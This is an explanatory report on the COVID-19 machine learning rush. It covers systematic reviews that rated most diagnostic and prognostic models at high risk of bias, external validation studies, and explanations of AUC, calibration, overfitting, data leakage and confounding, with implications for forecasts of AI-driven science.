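# What the COVID-19 machine learning rush implies for forecasts of AI-driven science

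## What was the pandemic machine learning rush?

The pandemic machine learning rush was a burst of research in 2020 and 2021 in which teams around the world tried to use machine learning against COVID-19. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Within months of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020, researchers had published programs meant to detect the disease on chest scans, estimate which patients would die, forecast case numbers and identify drugs to try. In systematic reviews, which gather and grade the published work on a question, researchers later judged nearly all the models for diagnosis and prognosis unfit for clinical use. Critics of the idea that AI will transform science now cite the episode as a warning.

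### What researchers built

*Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the early literature and found that most of the clinical work went into diagnosis from medical images. The standard laboratory test, PCR, took time and used scarce supplies, and COVID-19 leaves recognisable patterns in the lungs that show up on X-rays and CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-rays). A team would gather scans labelled as infected or not, then train a neural network by adjusting its many internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. Some teams had a more modest aim. In one project, a program outlined the damaged parts of the lung and radiologists corrected the outlines, which became new training examples. After 200 scans, the human time needed per scan had dropped from over 30 minutes to under 5.

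Other groups built programs that used blood tests and medical records to predict which patients would become severely ill, so that doctors could watch them more closely. Several of these programs relied on similar warning signs, such as high levels of lactic dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. To screen people outside hospitals, researchers tried using mobile phone recordings of coughs, and depth cameras to detect rapid breathing. Forecasters estimated how many cases would occur under different public policies and how many intensive care beds a hospital would need.

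The search for drugs was different because it produced lists of candidates to test in the laboratory. One team searched more than a billion chemical compounds for ones that might block an enzyme the virus needs. Simulating how each compound fits into the enzyme would have taken too much computing, so the team trained a neural network to predict the simulation's result. The team then simulated the 3 million compounds that the network ranked highest and published the top 1,000. Other teams used programs to design new molecules, or used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of the virus's proteins from their sequences.

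### How large the rush was

Counts of the papers differ about eightfold, mostly because the searches differed in scope. Shukla, Seth and Muhuri (2023), in *Artificial intelligence centric scientific research on COVID-19*, searched selected indexes of the Web of Science database for a few terms such as "machine learning" and found 2,434 publications by mid-August 2021. Rodríguez-Rodríguez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Big Data*, searched the larger Scopus database, also included big data and networked devices, and found 18,955 up to June 2021. The smaller count is probably the better guide to machine learning itself, though it omits most preprints, which are drafts posted before peer review.

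The best record of the tools themselves is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal BMJ that its authors updated as new work appeared. It covers prediction models, which are formulas or trained programs that use a person's data to estimate the chance of having the disease or of a later outcome such as death. The first version, dated 7 April 2020, covered 31 models (Links Medicus, *Systematic Review*, 2020). By February 2021 the total had reached 232 (BMJ, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models*, 2021). The final version, completed in July 2022 from searches that ended in February 2021, has 731 entries from 412 studies.

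That last number includes 225 entries in which researchers tested an existing prognostic model on new patients, so the number of distinct new models is closer to 500. But the total of 125 diagnostic models, 75 of them based on images, understates how many teams built one. The reviewers stopped adding diagnostic models after their third update, which searched the literature up to July 2020. Not all the models in the collection used machine learning. The simplest were pen-and-paper tools, as the review group explains on COVID-PRECISE's *Living Review* page.

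### What people expected

On 16 March 2020 the White House called on AI experts to help answer urgent scientific questions about the virus. The call accompanied the release of CORD-19, a collection of over 29,000 research articles in a form that programs could read. CSET's announcement, *Call to Action to the Tech Community*, quotes Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, as saying that the collection and the challenge would stimulate efforts that can "accelerate the path to solutions on COVID-19". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said that finding the right information among so many papers was one of AI's "most immediate and impactful applications".

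Laure Wynants, the epidemiologist who led the BMJ review, shared some of this optimism. In March 2020 she thought, "If there's any time that AI could prove its usefulness, it's now," as she recalled in MIT Technology Review's 2021 article *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid*.

Some people doubted from the start that AI would help much. That spring, Brookings' *A guide to healthy skepticism of artificial intelligence and coronavirus* described AI's likely effect on the outbreak as "probably small". It also disputed some coverage that credited BlueDot, a Canadian company, with predicting the outbreak. BlueDot's software flagged the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but a network of human volunteers had sent out a notice the day before, and Chinese officials reportedly knew of the virus from laboratory tests by 26 December. Enthusiasts soon tempered their claims too. In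 May 2020 the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *Covid-19 Will Accelerate the AI Health Care Revolution* that AI had so far helped "in only pockets of excellence", though he hoped it would do more later.

### Why the episode serves as a test

The pandemic offered close to ideal conditions for seeing what machine learning could do for an urgent scientific problem. Derek Driggs, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a big test for AI and medicine". Demand was enormous, since doctors were facing a disease they did not know how to manage. Kaggle, an online community for data science competitions, put the CORD-19 questions to more than 4 million members. Government bodies, Microsoft and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, provided money and staff time and helped to assemble the collection. Regulators were accommodating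 too. Experts brought together by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, credited much of what data analysis achieved to "the permissive nature of the regulatory environment", in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Data were the weak point. Research articles were abundant, and CORD-19 eventually passed a million of them, but a model that reads scans needs reliably labelled scans from many kinds of patient, and hardly any existed in early 2020. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) tracked uses of AI during the pandemic. Its *COVID-19 repository and public attitudes retrospective* (2021) concluded that, vaccine research aside, AI "did not play the outsized role many thought it would", and attributed this partly to a lack of access to COVID-19 data for training. Machine learning therefore received plenty of effort and attention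 but had little data or time, and a failure under those conditions is weaker evidence about a field where good data already exist.

This report examines the claim that AI will greatly speed up scientific discovery as researchers adopt it at every stage, from reading the literature to running experiments and writing up results. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this claim in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They cite the failure of the COVID-19 imaging tools as part of their evidence that a large number of AI papers need not bring progress.

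How the episode is used in forecasts depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases whose success rate serves as a forecast's starting point. If AI-driven science in general belongs in the same class as the pandemic tools, the starting point is low. It also depends on verification, the work of establishing by proof, experiment or trial that a proposed result is true. A program can list a thousand promising compounds in an afternoon, but researchers still have to test whether any of them works.

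### How to read a model's score

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is the most familiar measure but is easy to misread. In early 2020, the Chinese company Alibaba said its software could diagnose COVID-19 from CT scans with 96% accuracy. Brookings pointed out that such a number guarantees little. Suppose that 90 of 100 people are healthy and 10 are infected. A model that clears all the healthy people but catches only 6 of the infected is 96% accurate, even though it misses 40% of the infected people.

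Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which for these models is the same as the C index. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome, such as death, above a random patient without it. For example, a model might have predicted risks of 80% and 40% for two patients who later died, and 60%, 30% and 10% for three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and in five of them the one who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

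A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate risks. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death and about 20 of them die, it is well calibrated. If 40 die, it has understated the risk by half. The AUC would not reveal this error, because it depends only on the order of the risks. Halving every risk in the five-patient example leaves the AUC at 0.83. But a doctor who sends home everyone below a 10% risk would then also send home patients whose predicted risk had been between 10% and 20%.

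A model's test results depend heavily on which patients it is tested on. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source it was built on, such as a fifth of one hospital's patients set aside for testing. External validation uses a different source, such as other hospitals. A prospective test is stricter in another way, because the developers finalize the tool before testing it on cases that had not yet occurred or that nobody yet knew about. The number of patients matters too. One early study, whose result is listed in *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, reported an AUC of 0.90 for predicting death from CT scans, based on 27 patients. With so few patients, one or two unusual cases can noticeably change the result.

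Even a large test can overstate a model's performance. A confounder is a feature linked to both the data and the answer, which lets a model score well without detecting the disease. In an example from Brookings, photographs of malignant moles often included a ruler, and the model learned to look for the ruler. Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would be unavailable in real use. In the clearest case, the model has already seen the test cases. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) compares this to teaching to the test. Reviewers grade a study's risk of bias by judging how likely it is that flaws in its design or analysis distorted its reported performance.

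A new tool must also be compared with a baseline, the simplest existing method it has to outperform to be worth using. A weak baseline makes almost any tool look good. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, published in Understanding AI, describes this effect from the experience of a researcher who tried to solve physics equations with AI. Dozens of papers had claimed that AI was faster than standard numerical methods, some by a factor of a million. Most of the comparisons were unfair, and the advantage usually disappeared against the best conventional methods.

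### Five levels of contribution

Two surveys from the summer of 2020 seem to contradict each other. *A Survey on Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Against COVID-19* (2020) said AI had been "successfully applied to almost every corner of the COVID-19 battle". Bullock and colleagues found few applications mature enough to show any operational impact. Both can be true if "applied" means only that somebody wrote a paper. The table uses a model that reads chest scans to illustrate five things people may mean when they say a tool contributed.

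| Level | Meaning | Evidence for a chest-scan model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | A team has described the tool in a paper or preprint | The paper |
| 2. Valid on new data | The tool performs well on cases from outside the data used to build it | Good AUC and calibration at other hospitals, preferably in a prospective test |
| 3. Put to use | People run it in their ordinary work | Hospitals use it on incoming patients |
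| 4. Changed decisions | Somebody acts differently because of its output | Doctors isolate or treat patients they would otherwise have handled another way |
| 5. Improved outcomes | People fare better as a result | Fewer deaths or infections than in comparable hospitals without it, ideally in a randomised trial |

The same scale works for drug search with small changes. Level 2 is a laboratory result showing that the compound does what the program predicted, level 3 is a research group developing it further, level 4 is a trial or a prescription that would not otherwise have happened, and level 5 is a trial in which patients do better.

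Tools do not always reach the levels in order. Some hospitals used models that nobody had properly tested, which puts those models at level 3 without level 2. Using a tool also does not guarantee that it changes a decision. Brookings argued that most predictions matter only if they enable somebody to intervene, and gave the example of thermal cameras that companies were selling to detect fever in crowds. As many as 90% of the people such cameras flag may have no fever, so an airport that installs one also needs staff to stop people and check them with a proper thermometer.

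A tool can also lose its purpose without becoming less accurate. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from their review because laboratory tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. Doctors could by then usually diagnose COVID-19 with a swab test, so they had less need for a program that recognised it on a scan.

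## What did the systematic reviews find?

The systematic reviews found that published studies of COVID-19 prediction models rarely gave doctors good reason to trust the models. In the largest review, Wynants and colleagues rated 90% of the entries on prognostic models at high risk of bias. A team at Cambridge reviewed models for analyzing chest scans and judged that none had potential clinical use. In the first systematic comparison of published models on new patients, no model was consistently more useful than knowing a patient's age or oxygen level.

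All this work concerns the second of the five levels of contribution, whether a tool performs well on new data. None of the reviewers measured whether patients did better because a hospital used a model.

### How reviewers rate the risk of bias

Both review teams used PROBAST (the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), a set of 20 questions that reviewers answer from the paper describing a model. The questions cover four domains: the participants, the predictors (the facts about each person that go into the model), the outcome and the analysis. *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement* lists many of the questions. One is whether all the predictors would be available when doctors need the prediction. A model for deciding on arrival who needs intensive care would fail if it relied on a blood test from the third day. Another is whether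 the researchers kept the predictors out of the definition of the outcome. If low oxygen is both a predictor and part of the definition of "severe disease", the model will look more accurate than it is because it is partly predicting one of its own inputs.

*Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction* sets out how reviewers then combine the four domains. A model is rated high risk overall if any domain is high risk, low risk if all four are low risk, and unclear otherwise. *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted by machine learning* was stricter about models without external validation. It rated them high risk even if all four domains were low risk, unless the developers had used an exceptionally large sample and some internal validation.

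The worst domain decides the overall rating, so a study can recruit the right patients and define everything clearly, and still be rated at high risk of bias because of its statistics. Reviewers judge the evidence in the paper and don't test the model on patients themselves. A high rating means they think the reported performance is probably too good.

### The BMJ review

Wynants and colleagues began with 31 models from 27 studies, found in searches up to 24 March 2020. Eighteen were for diagnosis, ten for prognosis and three for predicting which members of the public would need hospital care. Those last three used American insurance records of people hospitalised with other respiratory infections, because their developers had no data on COVID-19 patients. The reviewers rated all 31 models at high risk of bias and advised doctors not to rely on them.

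For the final version, the team screened almost 127,000 titles, partly with an AI text-analysis program, and rated 606 prognostic entries for risk of bias. They rated 545 (90%) as high risk, 32 (5%) as unclear and 29 (5%) as low.

Even the 29 low-risk ratings make the literature look better than it was. The 606 entries consist of 381 new models and 225 validations of existing ones. Only seven of the new models, just under 2%, were rated low risk. The other 22 low-risk ratings went to validations from one study of 411 patients at a single London hospital. None of the remaining 203 validations was rated low risk.

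Peer review did not filter out the weak work. The systematic reviewers stopped adding preprints in July 2020, so all 499 entries added in the final update came from peer-reviewed articles. At least 438 of the 499 (88%) must have been at high risk of bias, and that minimum assumes every older prognostic entry was too.

Wynants and colleagues counted the commonest faults, and many entries had several.

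| Fault | Entries, out of 606 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients, or too few with the outcome | 408 | 67% |
| Incomplete or unsuitable measures of performance | 338 | 56% |
| Poor handling of missing data | 290 | 48% |
| No proper allowance for overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its sample | 250 | 41% |
| No validation at all, internal or external | 96 | 16% |

The median new model came from data on 414 people, of whom 74 had the outcome, such as death. The second number matters more, because a model learns by comparing people who had the outcome with people who didn't, and 74 is a small number to learn from. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten such events for each predictor. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* applies that rule to models for brain injury and notes that some statisticians now recommend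 at least 20. With 74 events, a model could use seven predictors if the minimum is ten events for each, but only three if it is 20. Validations had even fewer events, with a median of 42, although the usual recommendation is at least 100.

Researchers did not report how they handled missing data for 205 of the 606 entries, and for another 127 they excluded every patient with missing data. They plotted calibration for only 156 entries.

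Of the 545 entries rated at high risk overall, 530 were at high risk in the analysis domain, compared with 107 for participants, 106 for outcomes and 27 for predictors. In 151 entries, analysis was the only domain not at low risk, and Wynants and colleagues say that better statistical work could have avoided the problems in these. That seems a little optimistic, since PROBAST counts a small sample as a fault of analysis, and better statistical work can't add patients whom nobody recorded.

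The reviewers did eventually recommend eight models, after being unable to recommend any in earlier versions of the review. Each had performed adequately and had at least one study at low risk of bias. Four belong to QCovid, a British family of models for the general population, whose developers had data on millions of people. The reviewers still wanted further validation of all eight, ideally by independent teams, and warned that new variants, vaccination and better treatment would make the predicted risks less accurate over time.

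### The review of chest scans

The Cambridge team looked only at machine learning models that read chest X-rays or CT scans, so its review is the more direct evidence about AI. The team searched for work that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020 and found 2,212 papers. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 415, reading the full texts left 320, and checking documentation left 62.

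The documentation check tested whether a paper described its method well enough for another team to reproduce it. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had to satisfy eight items from a standard checklist for AI in medical imaging. Of the 254 deep learning papers, 215 failed, about half of them on at least three items. The most common problem, found in 132 papers, was an inadequate explanation of how the researchers chose their final model. Many papers also left out how the researchers prepared the images, though this description can be as simple as stating how they resized and cropped them.

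The 62 papers that remained were better documented than the rest, but their results were not much better supported. The team found 55 of them at high risk of bias in at least one domain, and the risk was unclear in at least one domain for the other seven. Forty-eight papers reported only internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but in one of these the researchers had unknowingly tested their model on images that were also in its training data, which leaves 12. Thirteen papers came with public code, and only seven of those included the trained model. The published scores were still high, with AUCs for deep learning on CT scans ranging from 0.70 to a perfect 1.00.

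The main weakness in the Cambridge team's review was the choice of participants, which differed from the main weakness in the BMJ review. The team rated 45 of the 62 papers (73%) at high risk of bias because of their participants, compared with 18% of the prognostic entries that Wynants and colleagues rated. Many imaging researchers had downloaded scans from public collections that anyone could contribute to, and they could not confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Developers who used hospital records usually knew who their patients were but had too few of them.

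The team concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because no paper combined a reproducible description, sound method and enough external validation. This conclusion is about what the papers had established, except for the 258 that failed the documentation check, whose models the team did not examine in detail. The team said that exclusion at that stage was no judgement on a paper's quality, and acknowledged that it had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals. Some of the excluded models may have worked, but nobody could have told from the papers.

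### Trying the models on new patients

External validation tests more directly whether a model works. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, did this with the records of 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital London between February and April 2020. Their study supplied all 22 low-risk validations in the BMJ review. They took candidate models from an early version of that review, rebuilt each one from its published description and applied it to the measurements from each patient's admission. Seventeen of the models were new and designed for COVID-19. The other five were older scores that hospitals already used for patients with suspected infections or other acute illness.

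Of the 411 patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than ordinary oxygen. The AUCs ranged from 0.56, little better than guessing, to 0.78. A new COVID-19 model and NEWS2, a British early warning score that predates the pandemic, tied for the highest AUC. Clinicians had developed NEWS2 by consensus, using routine observations such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate.

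Gupta and colleagues then compared the models with the simplest baseline, a single variable. Oxygen saturation on arrival predicted deterioration and age predicted death, each with an AUC of 0.76. Both are available within minutes of arrival.

A small difference in AUC might still matter to a doctor, so the team also calculated net benefit, which weighs the patients a model correctly flags against those it flags needlessly:

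net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × w

The weight w comes from the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would treat anyone with at least a 20% risk of death accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so w is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Suppose 28 of 100 patients will die, and a model flags 40 patients, of whom 20 will die. Its net benefit is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.15. Treating all 100 would give 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.10, so at this threshold using the model is better than treating everyone.

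The London team repeated this calculation for thresholds from 0 to 50%. They first adjusted every model to the hospital's own death and deterioration rates, which removed any disadvantage from poor calibration. At the higher thresholds, all the models did better than treating everybody. But none was consistently better than oxygen saturation alone at predicting deterioration, or than age alone at predicting death. Gupta and colleagues concluded that none could be recommended for routine use.

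This seems to conflict with the BMJ review. Two of the eight models that Wynants and colleagues named, those of Carr and Xie, were among the 22 in London, although the Carr model was a slightly different preprint version. Xie's model was named among the eight because of the London study. The two teams applied different standards. Wynants and colleagues asked whether a model performed adequately in a sound study, while Gupta and colleagues asked whether it added anything to what a doctor already knew. The second standard is better for a tool that takes staff time to install and use.

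The London study has two limitations. It covered one hospital in the first wave, and fewer than half the patients had results for two of the blood tests that some models need, so the team had to estimate the missing values. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) addressed the first limitation by testing eight models for predicting death on the pooled records of about 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries. The four models that ranked patients best appear below, with the scores their developers had published.

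| Model | AUC on the developers' original data | AUC in the developers' own validation | Average AUC in the 18-country study | Actual deaths for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Wang (clinical version) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 65 |
| Xie | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 96 |
| Hu | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 61 |

The four models' ranking on new patients is the reverse of their ranking on the original data. The 4C Mortality Score, a British points system, had the weakest published figures and was the only one of the four whose performance held up. Because hospitals did not all record the same data, the researchers tested each model on a different mix of patients, and they could test the 4C score on only six of the 27 groups. It still performed best after they adjusted for country. The other four models in the study had average AUCs below 0.70.

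The models' performance also varied from place to place, which the averages don't show. For the Hu model, de Jong and colleagues estimated that the AUC in a new group of patients could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and 0.92. Xie's model predicted roughly the right number of deaths overall, but it overestimated the risk for patients in the most danger and underestimated it for those in the least. The researchers advised adjusting even the two best models to local data before hospitals used them in routine care.

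The models did worst in intensive care, where doctors most needed help deciding how to use scarce beds. Meijs, van Kuijk and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting COVID-19 prognosis in the ICU remained challenging*, tested nine models on 551 patients in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany and found AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70. Only two models, including the 4C score, had both reasonable discrimination and moderate calibration. Part of the drop is to be expected, because developers had built most of the models on data from general hospital patients. Patients in intensive care are also all severely ill, so they differ less from one another and are harder to tell apart.

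Many models never reached tests like these. According to Wynants and colleagues, the papers behind 262 of the 381 new models did not give the underlying equation, though some offered a calculator or chart instead. Other models needed measurements that hospitals did not have. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) considered 144 models for testing on 11,338 patients in nine countries, including Nigeria, India and Zimbabwe, but could use only four. They dropped 35 for high risk of bias in the choice of participants or predictors, 94 because the data lacked the necessary measurements, and 11 because neither the paper nor its authors supplied the full model.

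Later work on the pandemic literature reached largely similar conclusions. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* (2024) covers 242 prognostic scores from a search that ran to February 2023, two years after the last search for the BMJ review. It examined in depth only the 49 points-based scores with a separate validation group, training data from more than one centre and an AUC of at least 0.75. Even among these, only five had a low risk of bias. The review recommended one score for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score, because it was the only one with enough validation in enough different settings.

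These studies are not fully independent of each other. Wynants co-authored the 18-country study, the intensive care study and the study of poorer countries, and Maarten van Smeden, another of the BMJ reviewers, worked on the London study. This overlap is a bigger concern for the PROBAST ratings, which require judgement, than for scores that anyone with the same patient records could recalculate.

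### What a high risk of bias does not prove

A model with a bad rating can still be useful. The best evidence comes from the four models that Damen and colleagues could test. All four had a high risk of bias in their analysis, yet they ranked patients in the nine countries reasonably well, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.84. The highest-scoring model was developed with 12 predictors and only 30 deaths, far too few by any rule of thumb. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.79, and it reached 0.84 on the new patients.

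The same model also shows why the reviewers worry, because about 44 patients died for every 10 deaths it predicted. A nurse could have used it to decide whom to see first, but a doctor who used it to decide who was safe to send home would have made dangerous mistakes. Damen and colleagues advised against using any of the four models in these countries without updating them.

The 4C Mortality Score is another model whose rating did not predict its performance. Meijs and colleagues note that an earlier version of the BMJ review rated its risk of bias "unclear", but it went on to outperform every other model in the 18-country study. The 2% of new models rated at low risk of bias are therefore the share whose papers contained convincing evidence that they worked. A forecaster who takes 2% as the success rate of pandemic AI is counting every undocumented or underpowered model as a failure, when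 some were probably just unproven.

PROBAST ratings also depend on who gives them. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* points out that many of the questions are open to interpretation, despite long instructions. Poor reporting can lower a rating as well. The January 2026 review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* decided against a full assessment with a newer version of PROBAST designed for AI, on the grounds that the results would mostly reflect information missing from older papers, not demonstrated bias.

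Ratings from other fields suggest that the pandemic literature was not unusually bad. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only 7 of 1,417 assessments, and most of the studies it covered did not report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence in Lymphoma Histopathology*, a 2025 review of AI for diagnosing lymphoma from tissue samples, found none at low risk among 41. Neither field was responding to an emergency. But *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, another 2026 review, rated 10 of 15 models for individual patients at low risk. The comparison is rough because different reviewers gave the ratings, but it counts against the idea that haste alone explains the COVID-19 results and makes those results more relevant to medical prediction in ordinary times.

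It is less clear how much these studies show about machine learning. Many of the models in the BMJ review were ordinary regressions, formulas that add up a few weighted predictors, which statisticians used long before the current interest in AI. All eight models in the 18-country study were developed with regression. Of the 22 models tested in London, 13 were points systems, including one derived with a machine learning method that builds decision trees, and the other nine calculated a risk by logistic regression. The more complex models were hardly tested. De Jong and colleagues left out models that read images, Gupta and colleagues left out those that needed CT scans, and Meijs and colleagues left out machine learning studies altogether. Small samples and missing calibration would have undermined the evidence for any kind of model. For neural networks that read scans, the main evidence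 is the Cambridge review, which contains no new test on patients.

Both reviews also cover only early work. The Cambridge search ended in October 2020 and the BMJ search in February 2021, before most of the world had vaccines and before developers could draw on a full year of patient data. Neither team could assess tools that hospitals or companies used without publishing them. Wynants and colleagues knew of some, including risk calculators that went online while the paper describing them was still under review.

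### Was it true that "none of them helped"?

In July 2021 MIT Technology Review summed up this research in the headline "Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid. None of them helped." The article drew on the BMJ review (which then covered 232 models), the Cambridge review and a report from the Alan Turing Institute. The Turing report summarised workshops held in late 2020, where the consensus among experts was that AI tools had made little impact, if any.

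The headline goes further than this evidence. Showing that no tool helped would have required following patients in hospitals that used the tools and comparing them with patients elsewhere, which neither review team had done. The article reports that some hospitals were using such tools, but Wynants could not find out which ones or how, and some doctors told her they were not allowed to say. She feared harms, but such secrecy hides benefits too.

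The article's numbers are also less precise than they look. The Cambridge team had 415 papers left after screening titles and abstracts, and assessed 62 of them in detail, but the article says the team looked at 415 published tools and found none fit for clinical use. The 232 models in the BMJ review included simple scoring charts that few people would call AI. Wynants and colleagues also singled out two of the 232 as promising enough for further testing, and a year later they named eight models with adequate performance.

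The headline was still close to right about what a hospital could safely adopt in mid-2021. Almost none of the published tools had good evidence behind them, and when the London team tested 22 of them, a doctor who knew the patient's age and oxygen level would have lost little by ignoring them all. It would have been accurate to say that almost none of the tools for diagnosis and prognosis had been shown to help. Neither review team looked at the search for drugs and vaccines.

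## Why did models with high scores fail on new patients?

Most of the models failed because their developers tested them on data that shared the flaws of the training data. A chance pattern, a duplicated image or the look of one hospital's X-rays can raise a model's score in such a test without helping it diagnose new patients. The main faults were overfitting, data leakage, confounding by source, recruitment bias and drift.

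### Overfitting

A model is most likely to overfit, or learn chance patterns, when its data include few events, such as deaths, for each predictor its developers tried. The median new model in the BMJ review had 74 events among 414 patients. With 20 candidate predictors, that is only 3.7 events per predictor.

Suppose one of the 20 candidates is a blood marker found in a fifth of patients and unrelated to survival. By chance, 28% of the patients who died (21 of 74) might have it, compared with 20% of the survivors. The model would then raise the predicted odds of death by almost 60% for anyone with the marker. If all 20 candidates were markers like this, about two would show a gap at least that large. With ten times as many patients, such a gap would almost never appear.

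Testing the model on the same patients cannot reveal the error, because the chance pattern is still in their data. Setting aside a fifth of the patients is better, but here it leaves only 83 people and about 15 deaths to test on. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 could easily score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94 on a test that small. A team that tries several models and publishes the one with the best test score will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck. Tests at other hospitals can also be too small. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external validation studies have too few patients to give reliable answers.

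Statisticians now prefer to calculate the sample each model needs instead of asking for ten events per predictor. The usual method comes from Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. It has three requirements, which *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* sets out. Overfitting of the predictors' effects must be small, the model's apparent fit must be close to its true fit, and the data must give a precise estimate of the overall risk. Developers calculate a sample size for each requirement and use the largest. The formula for the first is:

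n = p ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

Here n is the number of patients, p is the number of candidate predictors and ln is the natural logarithm. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the developers expect the model to explain. S is the shrinkage factor, the number they would multiply the estimated effects by to undo the expected overfitting. An S of 0.9 means about a tenth of each estimated effect is likely to be noise.

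*Development and validation of a prognostic model*, a study of long COVID, needed 1,006 patients for 12 candidate predictors, assuming an R² of 15% and a shrinkage factor (S) of 0.932. About 222 of those patients would have the outcome, or 18 for each predictor. With the same R², 20 candidate predictors and an S of 0.9, the formula gives about 1,100 patients. At the median pandemic model's event rate, roughly 196 of them would have the outcome, compared with the 74 that model had.

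The formula can also calculate S from the sample size. With 414 patients and 20 candidate predictors, S is about 0.78, so more than a fifth of the predictors' apparent strength should vanish in new patients. The model would overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. De Jong and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Xie's model in 18 countries.

The number of events needed per predictor varies widely. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, which concerns pregnancy complications, arrives at 7.9. Riley and colleagues calculated at least 23 for a model of blood clots in the veins, and they advise against any fixed rule.

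Developers must also count every predictor they tried, including those they dropped. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid* reports this unusually openly. The study had 27 children with a perforated appendix and three predictors in its model, apparently nine events per predictor. But the study chose the third predictor from four ultrasound signs after checking which were linked to perforation in the same children. That makes six candidates, so the real ratio is 4.5. If a COVID-19 team tried 20 blood tests and reported only the best five, its model would look much safer than it was.

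No such formula exists for neural networks, which can have millions of adjustable numbers and still sometimes work well on new data. The Cambridge team therefore used a rough guide, counting fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as high risk and more than 2,000 as low risk. Of the 32 diagnostic models whose training data the team could count, 19 were trained on fewer than 2,000 images of all kinds.

### Leakage through merged datasets

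Of the 62 imaging papers that the Cambridge team assessed in detail, 32 used public collections of scans. Some people combined these collections and posted the result under a new name, creating what the Cambridge team called "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset had merged several collections without realising that one already contained another.

A scan could therefore appear two or three times in the same download. When researchers split the images at random into a training set and a test set, copies of one scan could end up in both. A neural network can memorise individual images, so it can classify the copy correctly without learning anything about the disease. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of images that are new to it, and 30 of 100 test images are copies from the training set. It will get all 30 copies right and 49 of the other 70, for a score of 79%.

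The same thing can happen without any duplicates if one patient has several scans. A second X-ray of the same person shows the same ribs and often the same tubes and wires, and neighbouring slices of one CT scan are nearly identical. To avoid this, researchers have to split the data by patient. The Cambridge team asked authors to state how they had done so.

External validation should catch leakage, but only if the outside data share no images with the training data. The researchers who unknowingly tested their model on its own training images had trained it on two public collections and tested it on a third that already included both. Using a separate collection was the right precaution, but it failed because nobody had kept track of where the images came from.

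A subtler kind of leakage can affect a whole field, even if every team keeps its own training and test images apart. If hundreds of teams compete for the best score on one public collection, some methods will win because they happen to suit its peculiarities.

### Confounding by source

Public collections caused a bigger problem when the infected and uninfected patients came from different ones. Sixteen of the 62 imaging papers took their controls, the patients without COVID-19, from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Many did not mention this. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could score well just by telling adults from small children, which would not help it detect COVID-19 in a hospital ward full of adults. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets does not reveal this problem, because the test set has the same mix of infected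 adults and uninfected children.

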